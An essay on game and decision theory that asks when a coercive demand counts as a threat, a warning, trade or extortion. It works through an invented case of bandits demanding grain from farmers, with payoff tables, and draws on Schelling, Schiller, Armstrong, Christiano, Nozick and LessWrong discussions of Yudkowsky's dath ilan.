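# When carrying out a threat pays: threats and taking in decision theory

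## A demand backed by force, and two reasons for making it

In game theory and decision theory, a threat is an announcement that the speaker will make you worse off unless you do what they demand. Blackmail, kidnapping for ransom and protection rackets all take this form. Some writers on decision theory advise always refusing such demands, arguing that nobody profits from threatening a person who never gives in. This advice is easiest to accept when carrying out the threat would take effort or risk and gain the aggressor nothing. But the aggressor often profits from the harm itself, as when a robber whose victim refuses a demand can still empty the house. Theorists disagree about whether such a demand counts as a threat, and they have proposed several tests for deciding. The main rival accounts of rational choice (causal, evidential and functional decision theory) also do not all recommend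 the same answer to the robber.

In *Eli's shortform feed*, on the rationality and AI discussion forum LessWrong, Eli Tyre responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and decision theorist whose fiction includes a world called dath ilan, where people never give in to threats. Tyre first explained the reasoning behind that rule. People make threats because they expect that the target might yield. If the target has an ironclad policy of not yielding, making or carrying out a threat is pointless, and in the long run people stop making them. Tyre then described a farming family in early Greece, outside the protection of any city-state. Roving bandits, who he suggests could be the local government's soldiers, demand half the harvest on pain of death. According to the argument for refusing, the bandits have no reason to threaten the family. Tyre noticed that this assumes they would rather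 not carry out the threat. Hungry bandits may be quite willing to, because they could then take the food in the barn.

A commenter replied using the negotiation term "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", which means what a party can get if the talks fail. These robbers have a good alternative, because they can kill the farmers and take the grain. The commenter therefore thought that the people of dath ilan would hand over the wheat, and that Yudkowsky, as the commenter understood him, does not class "half your wheat or die" as a threat. This is hard to check against Yudkowsky's own words. Another participant, Multicore, wrote that the question of which demands count as threats runs through the last quarter of *Planecrash*, the long serial story in which Yudkowsky works the idea out, but that no single passage explains it in full.

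Tyre objected that if a demand stops being a threat whenever the speaker would gain by attacking, the advice never to give in is much weaker than it sounds. To follow it, the farmers must first work out whether the bandits really would kill and loot, and the bandits have good reason to look as if they would.

A participant called kave asked what the simple rule was, and Tyre answered that whenever someone credibly demands that you do X, and says that otherwise they will do Y to you, you should not do X. Kave then asked what "otherwise" meant. It might mean only that complying averts the harm, or also that refusing brings it on. The second reading is stronger, since it makes the harm depend entirely on the answer. Neither reading covers the speaker's motive for doing Y, which the commenter's distinction depends on. Bandits who would burn a field as a matter of policy could make the same demand,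 in the same words, as bandits who would strip it for food.

One participant, quetzal_rainbow, doubted that killing the farmers was profitable, since the bandits would have no one to take food from next year. Tyre denied that this left the bandits worse off. He argued that at worst the farmers fight to the death, and the bandits get a year's food and must think of something else next year. If they go home hungry, they must think of something else this year as well. He is right if the family would never hand over grain, but if it would do so next year, killing it deprives the bandits of future grain. Tyre's reply also assumes that the bandits would lose less by fighting desperate people than the grain is worth, which will be true at some farms and false at others.

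### Brute force and coercion

Strategists distinguished robbing someone from frightening him into paying long before this exchange. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". He called the first brute force and the second coercion. Brute force depends on strength, whatever the enemy wants, and Schelling remarks that it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion exploits what the victim wants and fears, so it needs a victim who can suffer or has something to lose.

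In Schelling's account, inflicting pain gains nothing directly. Apart from sport and revenge, its only use is to change what somebody does, so the power to hurt works best when its owner holds it in reserve. The victim gives in to avoid future violence, and past violence influences him only as a sample of what may follow. Brute force, by contrast, achieves nothing until someone uses it. A successful threat is one that nobody had to carry out, though Schelling adds that kidnapping for ransom is still violent even if the captive is returned unharmed.

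Coercion also depends on conditions that plain robbery does not. The victim has to know what the aggressor wants, and has to believe both that refusing will bring the pain and that complying will prevent it. If he expects to die either way, he has no reason to comply. Complying also has to be less bad for him than the pain. And the aggressor has to care more about what the victim can do for him than about seeing the victim suffer, or he would hurt the victim without making a demand.

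Schelling knew that real violence mixes the two. He points out that cavalry who killed Comanches to clear the land might have inflicted much the same suffering as cavalry who raided Comanche villages to make the survivors behave, but their purposes differed. Some acts, he says, both seize something and hurt someone, and some seizures are so violent that the prospect of them is enough to make people yield. His chapter includes two Persian threats that differ in what the Persians would gain by carrying them out. In an episode from Xenophon, a Persian commander burned villages to the ground and sent prisoners into the hills to tell the people there to come down and submit, or he would burn the other villages and destroy the crops. Burning the crops would gain him nothing unless it helped persuade people to submit. In an episode from Herodotus, Persian ambassadors had instructions to tell the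 Ionian cities that if they fought and lost, the Persians would sell them as slaves and confiscate their land. The Persians would have gained from carrying out this threat, because slaves could be sold and the land could grow food.

Farmers in north-western Nigeria have met both sorts of violence. The Global Initiative's *Armed bandits extort crop farmers amid dwindling alternative illicit revenue sources* reports that a bandit leader named Damina imposed a "farming tax" of 5 million naira (about 11,650 US dollars) on communities in Zamfara State in July 2022. The residents failed to raise the money, and a week later his men killed sixteen people at work on their farms. The killings raised no money and look like they were meant to make the next community pay, though the bulletin does not record the killers' motives. It does report that bandits in the region had lived largely off cattle rustling,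 which is taking in the plainest sense, and turned to taxing farmers as that income dwindled.

Schelling's terms are still in use, and *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, builds on them. It notes that military officers understand deterrence but dislike being told that their job is to threaten people. Schelling's two categories do not fully cover the case of Tyre's farmers, though, because the bandits are trying to make someone give them something and will take it if that fails.

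### The bandits in numbers

Tyre's thread puts no figures on the case, so the ones that follow are an invented illustration. The unit is a sack of grain. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, and here it is the sacks that party ends up with, after subtracting the worth of whatever it spent to get them. The harvest is 100 sacks and the bandits demand 50. If they attack, the farmers end with 0. (A family that may be dead has lost more than grain, but the bandits' sums do not depend on it.)

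Two numbers describe the bandits' position. The approach cost, k, is what they use up or risk in coming to make the demand, including food, worn-out horses and the chance of running into a patrol. It is 15 sacks, and they bear it whatever the farmers say. The attack value, v, is what they gain by attacking after a refusal, after subtracting their losses in the fight but not the approach cost. If a raid carries off 45 sacks and the bandits lose the equivalent of 15 in wounds and dead horses, v is 30. The three cases differ only in v. In case A the attack burns the crop and yields nothing, so v is −10, which is what the bandits lose in the fight. In case B they get away with a poor haul and v is 10. In case C the haul is good and v is 30.

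| What happens | Farmers | Bandits, case A (v = −10) | Bandits, case B (v = 10) | Bandits, case C (v = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers pay | 50 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Farmers refuse, bandits attack | 0 | −25 | −5 | +15 |
| Farmers refuse, bandits leave | 100 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Bandits stay at home | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The demand in case A is a pure threat: the harmful act behind it leaves the aggressor worse off, and the aggressor would not do it unless it expected demands to work. Cases B and C are coupled threats, in which the act yields something of value, here loot. In case C the loot alone is worth the journey, so those bandits would rob the farm even if they knew that no farmer ever paid. This report calls an aggressor a taker, and its act taking, if it harms a target for what the act itself yields, whatever the target's habits. A taker still has a reason to ask first, since 35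 sacks without a fight are better than 15 with one. The farmers in case C also do better by paying, because they keep 50 sacks instead of none.

An announced act is credible if the speaker would prefer to carry it out when the time came. Suppose the farmers in case A refuse. The bandits are already at the gate and the 15 sacks are gone. Burning the field would bring their total to −25, while riding away would leave it at −15. They would rather ride away, and farmers who know the numbers can call their bluff. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling separates threats that people believe without further effort from those that the speaker has to make credible. He describes a paradox of deterrence: the harm a speaker would suffer by carrying out a threat need not matter much, provided the other side believes the threat. The bandits' threat in case A therefore depends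 on the farmers believing it.

The usual solution is commitment, a step that binds a party to a later act it would otherwise not choose. A bargainer can gain power over an adversary by giving up some of his own freedom. A bandit chief, for example, might swear before his men to burn every farm that refuses, knowing that they will desert him if he spares one. He would then lose more by sparing a farm than by burning it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short look back at his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling recalls that he came upon the idea as a graduate student. He admits that he was reading reviews of the founding treatise of game theory, not the treatise itself.

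Targets can also bind themselves by adopting a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does in every situation it may meet. Take a family in case A that faces a chief with such an oath. Once the bandits arrive, paying keeps 50 sacks and refusing keeps none. But if the bandits know beforehand that this family always refuses, they know the oath would make them lose 25 by coming, so they stay at home and the family keeps all 100. The policy is worth having even though following it would be ruinous if the bandits ever came. RHollerith, another participant in Tyre's thread, took the claim about dath ilan to be about a policy of this kind. On this reading, giving in may well make sense for one family, but a society with enough internal coordination can profit from a categorical rule, and it might have to punish members who break it.

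In the same thread, however, Vladimir_Nesov argued that threateners can commit themselves too, by adopting a policy of always enforcing and judging it by their total losses across all the farms they visit, not the loss at any one. RobertM objected that nobody would want such a policy in a world where targets never pay, because every enforcement would be a waste. Nesov replied that the outcome depends on which side can back its commitments with more strength. If the enforcers prevail, most targets pay and the enforcers seldom have to take a loss. The table supports both arguments. With bandits who always burn after a refusal, case A is profitable only if more than five farms in twelve pay. Below that share, RobertM's objection holds and the bandits stop. Above it, they can continue, and each farm that decides to pay reduces their losses from keeping the oath.

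None of this helps the farmers in case C. A known policy of refusal does not keep those bandits at home, because the trip brings them 15 sacks even if every farmer refuses. *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*, another LessWrong post, advises a reader who knows nothing about the other party's payoffs simply not to give in. A commenter replied that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car will swerve, and should. A reputation for never swerving has no effect on whether a boulder rolls. Likewise, a reputation for refusing does not deter the bandits of case C, although, unlike the boulder, they will leave in exchange for grain.

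Case B is harder to classify. If the farmers refuse once the bandits are at the gate, attacking leaves the bandits at −5 and riding away leaves them at −15, so they attack without needing an oath to bind them. Their announcement is credible and they seem to have a real interest in the barn, so at that moment they look to the farmers just like the bandits of case C. Yet they would not have come for the loot alone, since an expedition that ends in an attack leaves them 5 sacks poorer than staying home. They came because they hoped the farmers would give in, and the journey is worth making if more than one farm in eight does. Should the farmers treat this demand like the threat to burn the field, or like a visit from robbers who were coming anyway? And should they judge it by the bandits' choice at the gate, where attacking is better than leaving, or by their choice at camp, where staying home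 is better than setting out to attack?

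## Whether carrying out the threat pays the aggressor

Once the farmers have refused, the bandits may prefer to attack or to ride away. Game theorists have long used this preference to separate threats from other announcements of harm. In Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition), a speaker makes a threat when he says he will do what he "would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred". The contingency here is the farmers' refusal. The speaker gives up his freedom to choose, and if the threat fails, he ends up worse off than he needed to be.

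People also say "threat" when a speaker merely points out that he would have good reason to do the harm. In Schelling's example, a landowner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is describing what he would want to do if the man stayed, while one who says he will shoot would normally rather not. Schelling suggested calling the remark about the police a "warning". It changes nothing if the trespasser already knows it. Otherwise he learns something true, and both men gain because they avoid an outcome that neither wants. In an earlier paper, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling made the same distinction but called both cases threats. A country that threatens to fight if attacked is only communicating its incentives, whereas a driver who threatens to ram a car that will not give way has no incentive to do it, either before the event or after.

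Philip Straffin's textbook *Game Theory and Strategy* gives a simpler account. Alice threatens Bob when she tells him that if he does X, she will do Y, and Y would leave both of them worse off than if she held back. If Y would benefit Alice, she cannot use it as a threat, because Bob will assume she is going to do it anyway. She can instead promise to refrain from Y if Bob does what she wants. Refraining helps Bob but leaves Alice worse off than doing Y.

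As with coercion in general, Bob has to believe the threat, lose more from Y than he gains from X, and expect that complying will spare him from Y. He can expect to be spared because carrying out Y would also harm Alice.

The bandits of case A, who can only burn the crop, easily meet two of these conditions. The threatened harm is large enough, because refusing saves the farmers 50 sacks but the fire would destroy all 100. The farmers can also count on the bandits to leave after a payment, since the bandits would then lose 10 sacks by burning the field and gain nothing. It is harder for the bandits to make the threat believable, since they would rather leave than burn the field. Schelling treats commitment as a penalty that the speaker attaches to backing down, and he shows that a penalty below a certain size has no effect. For the chief who swears to burn every farm that refuses, that size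 is 10 sacks. If he would lose only 8 sacks' worth of deserters by sparing a farm, he would still spare it, and farmers who know the figures can ignore the oath.

Some writers, including Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in their textbook *Games and Decisions*, also require that the threatened act hurt the target more than the speaker. Schelling disagreed, arguing that a target who believes the speaker is bound compares only his own two outcomes, not what the speaker would suffer. He quotes an old history of India on the Bhats and Charans, bards who carried bullion through country where a strong escort would not have been enough. A bard whom robbers approached announced that he would gash his own limbs and, if that failed, stab himself through the heart or behead his child. Few robbers wanted to be responsible for that. Slantchev (2014) also argues against this condition in the lecture notes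 *National Security Strategy*.

Schelling does allow that the speaker's own loss matters when targets sometimes make mistakes or misjudge him. In Case A, if the bandits lost 30 sacks instead of 10 each time they burned a field, they would need more than nine farms in sixteen to pay, instead of more than five in twelve.

### The robber who would rather shoot

Readers of Yudkowsky's fiction have argued over whether an armed robber's demand fits the textbook definition of a threat. One thought it obviously does, since most robbers would rather not shoot anyone. Another pointed out that a robber who gives up when her victim resists may well go to prison for a long time. If killing him and taking his things is better for her than giving up, "your money or your life" is not a threat by this definition.

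The first reader answered that it depends on the house, since neighbours might hear the shot and remember the number plate. If shooting does make the robber safer, she would also have a reason to shoot the victim after he has handed everything over. He would then have no reason to cooperate unless she could convincingly promise not to kill him, which is hard for someone who has just shown that she is willing to kill.

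To get round this, the same reader supposed that the police investigate murders thoroughly but make little effort over a robbery that leaves the victim tied up and unhurt. A robber who has got what she came for then has a reason not to shoot. If she would still shoot a victim who refuses, she does not have to seem mad or furious, only to tell him the truth and be believed. He is better off for hearing the threat, because she would kill him if he were deaf or did not speak her language. If she would rather not shoot a victim who refuses, she has to lie, or work herself into a rage so that she will. In that case the victim would be better off if she could see that he did not understand her, because she would probably give up and leave.

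That suggests asking, as a practical check, whether the target would be better off if the speaker knew the target could not hear the demand. The speaker has to know, because a robber who is unaware that her victim is deaf works herself up all the same. Schelling had made a similar observation about people who arrange to be out of reach. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, but being out of town does not help once the racketeer has committed himself and sent the messenger. Aggressors can use the same defence. Schelling imagines a gunman with six bullets holding up twenty men. They could threaten to rush him together, but not if he understands only a foreign language.

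The distinction also applies in business. Suppose a company writes to tell a supplier that it will stop buying next month unless the price drops by 5 per cent. If the company has found another seller who charges 5 per cent less, the supplier is glad to be told, because otherwise it would lose the customer without a chance to match the offer. If the company has no better offer and hopes it will not have to choose between leaving and backing down, the supplier would have been better off without the letter. Most people would call only the second letter a threat, though both could have the same wording.

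### Why a paid bandit might attack as well

The bandits in cases B and C would rather attack than leave after a refusal, so by Schelling's test neither group is making a threat. They are warning the farmers that they will attack if refused, and promising not to attack if paid. Once these bandits are at the gate, the farmers are better off hearing the offer.

The warning gives the farmers no reason to pay unless they think the bandits might keep their promise not to attack after a payment. Let p be the chance of an attack after a refusal and q the chance of an attack after a payment. Refusing then leaves the farmers with 100 × (1 − p) sacks on average, and paying leaves them with 50 × (1 − q). In cases B and C an attack is certain after a refusal, so p is 1 and refusing leaves them with nothing. They should then pay if there is any chance that the bandits will keep their word. If they think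 an attack after a refusal is only 80 per cent likely, refusing leaves them with 20 sacks on average, and they should pay only if q is below 60 per cent.

In case C, the bandits could gain by taking the 50 sacks and then raiding the barn anyway. When they raid the full barn, they carry off 45 sacks and lose the equivalent of 15 in the fighting. If they carry off the same share from the half-empty barn, they get 22.5 sacks for the same losses, so breaking their word gains them another 7.5. In case B, the losses are the same, but a raid on the full barn brings in only 25 sacks. A raid after payment would bring in 12.5, which is less than the 15 lost in fighting, so the bandits would leave without raiding.

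On these figures, the farmers can rely least on the promise when attacking is most profitable. The figures also show a gap in the textbook argument that Bob will expect a profitable harm "anyway". In case B, the attack is profitable after a refusal but unprofitable after a payment. Similarly, the landowner wants the police only if the trespasser stays. A warning in either situation can persuade people without an oath or contract.

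The bandits in case C need a way to make their promise believable. In Schelling's essay, a promise is a commitment to the other party, and a bargain needs one whenever it leaves somebody with an incentive to cheat. Companies can borrow money partly because lenders can sue them. The farmers can't sue the bandits, but the bandits may have a reputation to protect. If word of one broken promise leads one other farm to refuse, the bandits get 15 sacks there instead of 35, and that loss of 20 is larger than the 7.5 they gained by breaking the promise.

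Schelling's other remedy is to divide a bargain into small steps, so that neither side has to trust the other with much. It would only partly work here. Suppose the farmers hand over 10 sacks a month for five months, ignoring the cost of the extra journeys and what the family eats. At the start, a raid would net the bandits 30 sacks, while leaving the farm alone would bring them 50. Before the last payment, with 60 sacks in the barn, a raid would net 12 and the payment would bring only 10, so the bandits would raid unless they also wanted something from next year's harvest.

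The *Social Dilemmas Strategic Moves Worksheet*, a handout for a college course, contains a kidnapping game in which the same problem leads to the hostage's death. The hostage decides whether to pay, then the kidnapper kills or releases him, and a released hostage decides whether to go to the police. The kidnapper gains 5 from a ransom, loses 2 if the hostage reports him, and loses 1 if he kills the hostage. The hostage loses 10 if he dies and 2 if he pays, and gains 1 from reporting. The handout leaves the solution to the students, who can find it by working back from the last move. A released hostage will report, so the kidnapper loses less by killing him than by releasing him, whether or not the ransom was paid. The hostage can see this, so he does not pay, and the kidnapper kills him.

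| What the two can credibly say | What happens | Hostage | Kidnapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No ransom, hostage dies | −10 | −1 |
| Hostage promises silence | No ransom, kidnapper releases him | 0 | 0 |
| Hostage promises silence, kidnapper threatens to kill if unpaid | Hostage pays, goes free and keeps quiet | −2 | 5 |
| Kidnapper promises to release a hostage who pays | Hostage pays, goes free and reports | −1 | 3 |

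In the last row the kidnapper needs no threat, because he would kill the hostage anyway if the ransom weren't paid. Like the bandits of case C, he needs a believable promise, and keeping it leaves him with 3 instead of the 4 he would get by killing the hostage after being paid. Once he trusts the hostage's promise of silence, he would rather release the hostage than kill him, even without a ransom. "Pay or die" then changes from a warning into a threat, and the kidnapper has to commit himself to it if he wants the ransom. Schelling considered how a hostage could make such a promise believable. The hostage might confess to something the kidnapper could blackmail him with or, if he had nothing to confess, commit a crime in front of the kidnapper.

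Some aggressors must commit to a promise as well as a threat. In an example from Schelling, the aggressor gets 2 if he lets a refusal pass and 1 if he punishes it. If the target complies, the aggressor gets 5 by striking him anyway and 4 by leaving him alone. The threat alone fails because the target would get 0 if he complied and was then struck, but 1 if he refused and was punished. If the aggressor also promises not to strike a target who complies, complying is worth 4 to the target, and he gives in. Schelling observes that, for the same reason, a government that wants spies to come forward must offer them immunity as well as vow to hunt them down.

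### Schiller on threats that suit the speaker

In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Henry Ian Schiller treats threatening as a speech act, something people do by speaking, and defines it by what it characteristically aims at. He calls a player "under threat" when her favourite option is likely to bring retaliation from the other player. To threaten someone is to try to make her accept that she is now in a game where she is under threat. This definition avoids the strange conclusion that a robber stops threatening her victim as soon as shooting him suits her.

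Schiller explains this with an example in which Biggs is standing over a box with the last slice of pizza and Wedge is across the room. Taking the slice is worth 5 to Biggs, and leaving it is worth 0 to him and 3 to Wedge. Wedge tells him that she will punch him if he takes it. If he believes her, taking the slice leads to a further stage of play, or subgame, in which she punches him and he ends up with −10. Schiller uses a symbol instead of a number for Wedge's payoff from the punch, so the definition applies whether or not she would regret it. Schiller's footnote gives a version in which she gets 1 from punching Biggs and 0 from letting him eat.

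For Schiller, self-interest matters because it can make a threat credible. A sadist's threat is credible because he would plainly enjoy carrying it out. Someone who expects many more disputes over pizza may also be credible, if a reputation for punching is worth having. The barn full of grain makes the bandits' threat easier to believe on Schiller's account, whereas on Schelling's it turns their demand into a warning.

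Schiller distinguishes threats from warnings differently. A warning tells someone about the game she is already in, and a threat changes the game. "The bridge will break if you cross" is a warning. So is a bystander's remark that Wedge will punch Biggs, because the bystander has no control over what Wedge does. Schiller finds it harder to classify the words of a man who says "If you cross I'll push you" because he believes he will in fact push. The man still has a choice to make after the other person steps onto the bridge, but it may be unclear whether he is reporting a settled decision or making one. Schiller does not count a reminder of a convention as a threat if the listener ought to know of the convention.

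By this account, all three groups of bandits are threatening the farmers, unless raids on farms that refuse are already an established custom in the district. A neighbour who runs ahead to say the bandits are coming is giving a warning in every case. This usage is closer to how people talk than Schelling's, but it is less help to a family choosing a policy, because a reputation for refusing would keep away the bandits in case A but not those in case C.

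### What brought the bandits to the gate

The classical test counts some defensive announcements as threats. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A player who announces that she will reject anything under half is saying she will do something that harms them both. By the classical test that is a threat, although many people would call it standing up for a fair share. The same goes for a family in case B that lets it be known that it never pays. If the bandits come anyway, its refusal leaves the family 50 sacks worse off and the bandits 40 worse off. Anyone who advises people to refuse threats and make none will need a narrower definition, because under this one, announcing that you refuse threats can itself be a threat.

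A more serious difficulty is choosing when to assess the aggressor's incentives. Schelling saw that commitment blurs his distinction between threats and warnings. If a speaker binds himself and then announces it, the binding changes his real incentives, and the announcement is "in effect" a warning. Once the chief in case A has sworn his oath, he would rather burn the field than spare it. His demand counts as a threat only if we judge it by what he wanted before he swore.

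If it is right to go back to before the oath, it seems equally right to go back to before the journey. The bandits in case B would attack once they had reached the gate, but they would not have left camp just for the loot. The classical test uses the attack value, v, but leaves out the approach cost, k. For bandits who expect a refusal, the decision to set out depends on v − k, which is −5 in case B and 15 in case C.

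The check about deafness also gives two answers in case B, depending on when the bandits find out that nobody on the farm can understand them. If they find out at the gate, they attack, and the family loses the 50 sacks it could have saved by paying. If they find out at camp, they have no reason to go, and the family keeps everything. In case C, the family loses its harvest no matter when the bandits find out.

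Case B can arise without any violence. Suppose the company that buys from the supplier could save 50,000 dollars a year by switching to a cheaper rival. Switching would cost 30,000, and the company has already spent 25,000 finding the rival. Counting only one year's savings, it would now gain 20,000 by switching, so it would carry out the threat in its letter. But searching and switching together cost 55,000, so it would not have paid for the search unless it hoped the supplier would cut its price instead.

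A family that sorts demands by what the aggressor prefers after a refusal will treat case B as a warning and pay 50 sacks. Bandits who know this will come, because each farm that pays leaves them 35 sacks better off. If they knew the family would refuse, they would stay at camp, and the family would keep all 100 sacks.

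## What would have happened without the demand

The bandits in case B will attack if the farmers refuse, but they came only because they hoped the farmers would pay. To account for this, several writers compare the target's outcome with a baseline, the outcome the target would have had without the demand. A family that would have kept its whole harvest is worse off once the bandits arrive, whatever it answers. If the bandits were going to empty the family's barn anyway, the demand gives it a chance to save half.

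Stuart Armstrong, who has written about AI safety and decision theory on LessWrong, drew the comparison as a game tree with two players. The extorter moves first and either makes a threat or does nothing, which leads to the default outcome. After a threat, the victim surrenders or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or drops it.

Armstrong distinguishes extortion from ordinary bargaining by where the victim ends up if he resists and the extorter carries out the threat. He does not think a threat alone is enough, since people haggling over a price also threaten to walk away. A shopper who rejects a seller's last price goes home with the money he came with, which is the default. A victim of extortion ends up worse off than the default, so he would have preferred an extorter who could not make believable threats. The extorter made the threat only to get the victim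 to surrender.

Whether a demand is fair does not determine whether it counts as extortion. Armstrong says that many boycotts in the American civil rights movement could count as extortion, depending on the default. A boycott leaves a bus company worse off than if its passengers had kept riding, but no worse off than it would be among people who had never promised to ride.

In the bandits' case, if peace is the default, the farmers start with 100 sacks. An attack leaves them with none, so a family that resists any of the three demands ends up below the default. But if the bandits in case C had been unable to demand grain, they would have raided the farm, for a net gain of 15 sacks. If that raid is the default, the farmers end up with nothing whether they resist a demand or never receive one, so Armstrong's condition fails.

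Armstrong thinks extortion is hard to identify in real life largely because people disagree about the default. When firefighters strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public. He thinks settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can plan around a default they know. That may work for a city and a union that have to deal with each other again, but it doesn't help a farmer facing bandits who recognise no rules.

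A commenter replied by suggesting not to start from defaults, because they draw attention to social norms. He proposed asking instead what the other party would have done if that party had thought extortion, or trade, was impossible. He distinguished this from asking what would have happened if the extorter had decided not to extort. The two questions differ in case B, because a bandit chief who decided at the gate to say nothing would still raid the barn.

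### Being known as someone who pays

An extorter does not have to make a demand. In *Implicit extortion*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a manipulator who hurts the target whenever it fails to do what he wants. Suppose he asks for 100 dollars a day without saying what happens if the target refuses, and launches a cyberattack on any day he is not paid. Each attack costs him 500 dollars and the target 150. A target that usually repeats what has worked, but tries refusing one time in ten, soon finds that paying is cheaper. Over ten requests, the manipulator collects 900 dollars and spends 500 on one attack, for a profit of 400. Christiano is mainly concerned with software that learns from rewards, but he thinks people and organisations are vulnerable too.

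A reader objected that this still left the problem of telling extortion from trade. Christiano answered that you are worse off if others expect you to pay extorters, and better off if they expect you to pay trading partners. He was willing to use this as a definition, though he acknowledged that there might be better ones and that the boundary is blurry.

The reader was not satisfied, because people pay only when they expect to do better by paying. He asked how to categorize three remarks: "pay me $5 or I won't give you this hamburger", a demand for $60 backed by a lock on your storage unit, and a hint that people who don't tip get a carelessly made latte.

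A cook who knows you never pay will not make you a hamburger. In the storage unit case, the answer depends on who is demanding the 60 dollars. If it is rent, a landlord who knew you would not pay would never have rented you the unit, so it helps to be known as someone who pays. If a stranger bought the lock to get money out of you, he would have left you alone had he known you would refuse. The latte case is also unclear, because the barista may take extra care with drinks for people who tip, or she may be spoiling drinks that she would otherwise have made properly.

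Another reader mentioned nineteenth-century railway companies that fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches so that passengers would buy second-class tickets. If nobody had been willing to upgrade, the companies would have had no reason to pick the worse benches. So the passengers were worse off because the companies knew some of them would pay more, unless the companies would otherwise have raised the third-class fare.

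If the farmers are known to pay, they keep 50 sacks in all three cases. If they are known to refuse, the bandits stay away in cases A and B and the farmers have 100 sacks, but in case C they have none. The demand in case B is therefore extortion by Christiano's test, although it was a warning by Schelling's.

| Test | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the bandits rather leave than attack after a refusal? (Schelling) | Yes: threat | No: warning | No: warning |
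| Does an attack leave the farmers worse off than peace? (Armstrong, with peace as the default) | Yes: extortion | Yes: extortion | Yes: extortion |
| Does being known to pay make the farmers worse off? (Christiano) | Yes: extortion | Yes: extortion | No: trade |

"Trade" is an odd word for case C, since the farmers would be better off if these bandits did not exist. One of Armstrong's readers proposed testing for this by asking whether you would regret having met the other party. You would not regret meeting a trader who sold you something you badly needed, but you would regret meeting someone who caused your trouble and then charged you to end it. An insurer can describe the danger of a house fire without setting one, but a protection racket has to burn somebody's property or at least show that it could.

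By this standard the bandits of case C are extortionists. That seems right for assigning blame, but it doesn't settle whether a reputation for refusing would protect the farmers. The farmers are in a position described by the commenter who had suggested dropping defaults. He wrote that if someone was going to hit him anyway, he would like to be able to pay a little to be hit less hard.

A reputation may also cover several kinds of aggressor. Suppose that one band a year comes near the farm, with a 30 per cent chance of being like the bandits of case C and a 70 per cent chance of being like those of case B. A family known to refuse every band keeps an average of 70 sacks a year, compared with 50 for a family known to pay every band. If the chance of meeting case C bandits rises to 60 per cent, refusing every band leaves only 40 sacks on average, so paying every band is better. If the family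 could tell the bands apart, a reputation for paying only case C bandits would leave it with an average of 85 sacks when the chance of meeting them is 30 per cent and 70 sacks when it is 60 per cent.

### Killers, taxpayers and borrowers

*Planecrash*, a serial by Yudkowsky and the pseudonymous lintamande, contains a similar test. To check whether an announced act counts as a threat in dath ilan, you suppose the target's behaviour would not change and ask whether the act would still make sense.

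The story contrasts a city that exiles killers with a government that crucifies people who refuse to pay their taxes. Exiling a killer makes the remaining citizens safer even if the prospect of exile has never deterred anyone. When the government crucifies a man for not paying, it gets no money and loses a possible taxpayer, so crucifixion makes sense only to frighten people into paying. The dath ilani thought it dangerous to build a civilisation on threats, because such a civilisation would stop working if people began to behave more rationally.

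One reader gives a slightly different account of their government, saying that it imposes only penalties it would still have a reason to impose after somebody had broken the law. Like Schelling's test, this criterion would not count the demand in case B as a threat, even though those bandits would never have ridden out against farmers whose behaviour they could not change.

Most punishments are harder to classify than crucifixion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with a simple example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. She demands $1,000 not to press it. She plainly would not press it if she could not influence Bob. The post notes that people disagree about where extortion ends and trade or a legitimate threat begins, and gives criminal prosecution as an example. Jailing a burglar stops him from burgling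 houses for a while, but much of the reason for punishing him is to deter others.

Borrowers could get into trouble by refusing everything that sounds like a threat. A LessWrong reader gave the example of a lender who says "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". The reader proposed that this is not a threat if carrying it out leaves the lender no worse off than if the lender had never said it. The lender can sell a repossessed house, so he would repossess it even if he knew that the borrower ignored all letters.

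This rule compares carrying out the announced act with never having made the demand, whereas Schelling compares it with doing nothing after a refusal. The difference matters in case B, where the bandits would rather attack than leave after a refusal, but would have done better never to come and make the demand.

But suppose the house would sell for less than it costs to evict the family. The lender might still repossess it to keep other borrowers paying. Under the rule in *Planecrash*, that would be a threat, because its only purpose is to influence borrowers. By Christiano's test it is still trade, since lenders do not give mortgages to people they know will not repay. The tests give different results because the *Planecrash* rule covers only the harmful act, while Christiano's also counts the loan that a good reputation brings.

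Readers have also disagreed about schools. In *Rational actors don't respond to threats*, a LessWrong discussion of the story, one reader denies that teachers who punish pupils are making threats. He calls it reinforcement and thinks the teachers in the story do it badly for other reasons. But the manipulator who sends cyberattacks without announcing them is also using reinforcement. A teacher who would stop punishing a pupil once she saw it had no effect is relying on the pupil's response, as the manipulator relies on his target's, whether or not she announced the punishment.

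Even the dath ilani do some things only because of how others will respond. They refuse unfair offers, even when accepting would leave them better off, so that people will make fair ones. If this is acceptable and crucifying taxpayers is not, the difference must depend partly on what counts as a fair outcome, not only on what each side would otherwise have done.

### What was likely and what was owed

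The philosopher Robert Nozick combined both considerations into one baseline in "Coercion" (1969). For Nozick, a proposal is a threat if the announced act would leave the recipient worse off than the expected course of events, as Einer Elhauge explains in *Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings* (2015). Nozick meant "expected" to "straddle predicted and morally required".

The predicted outcome and the morally required one are usually the same, because most strangers don't raid other people's barns and shouldn't. They differ in case C, where the farmers could predict a raid that would leave them nothing, but the bandits should have left them all 100 sacks. On Elhauge's reading, Nozick would call the demand a threat because the farmers would prefer the morally required outcome to the predicted one.

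In an example from a LessWrong discussion, a passer-by offers to pull a drowning child out of a pond for 1,000 dollars. If the default is that strangers do nothing, the passer-by is selling a service. Many people would still call the offer extortion, because they use a moral baseline: he ought to save the child for free.

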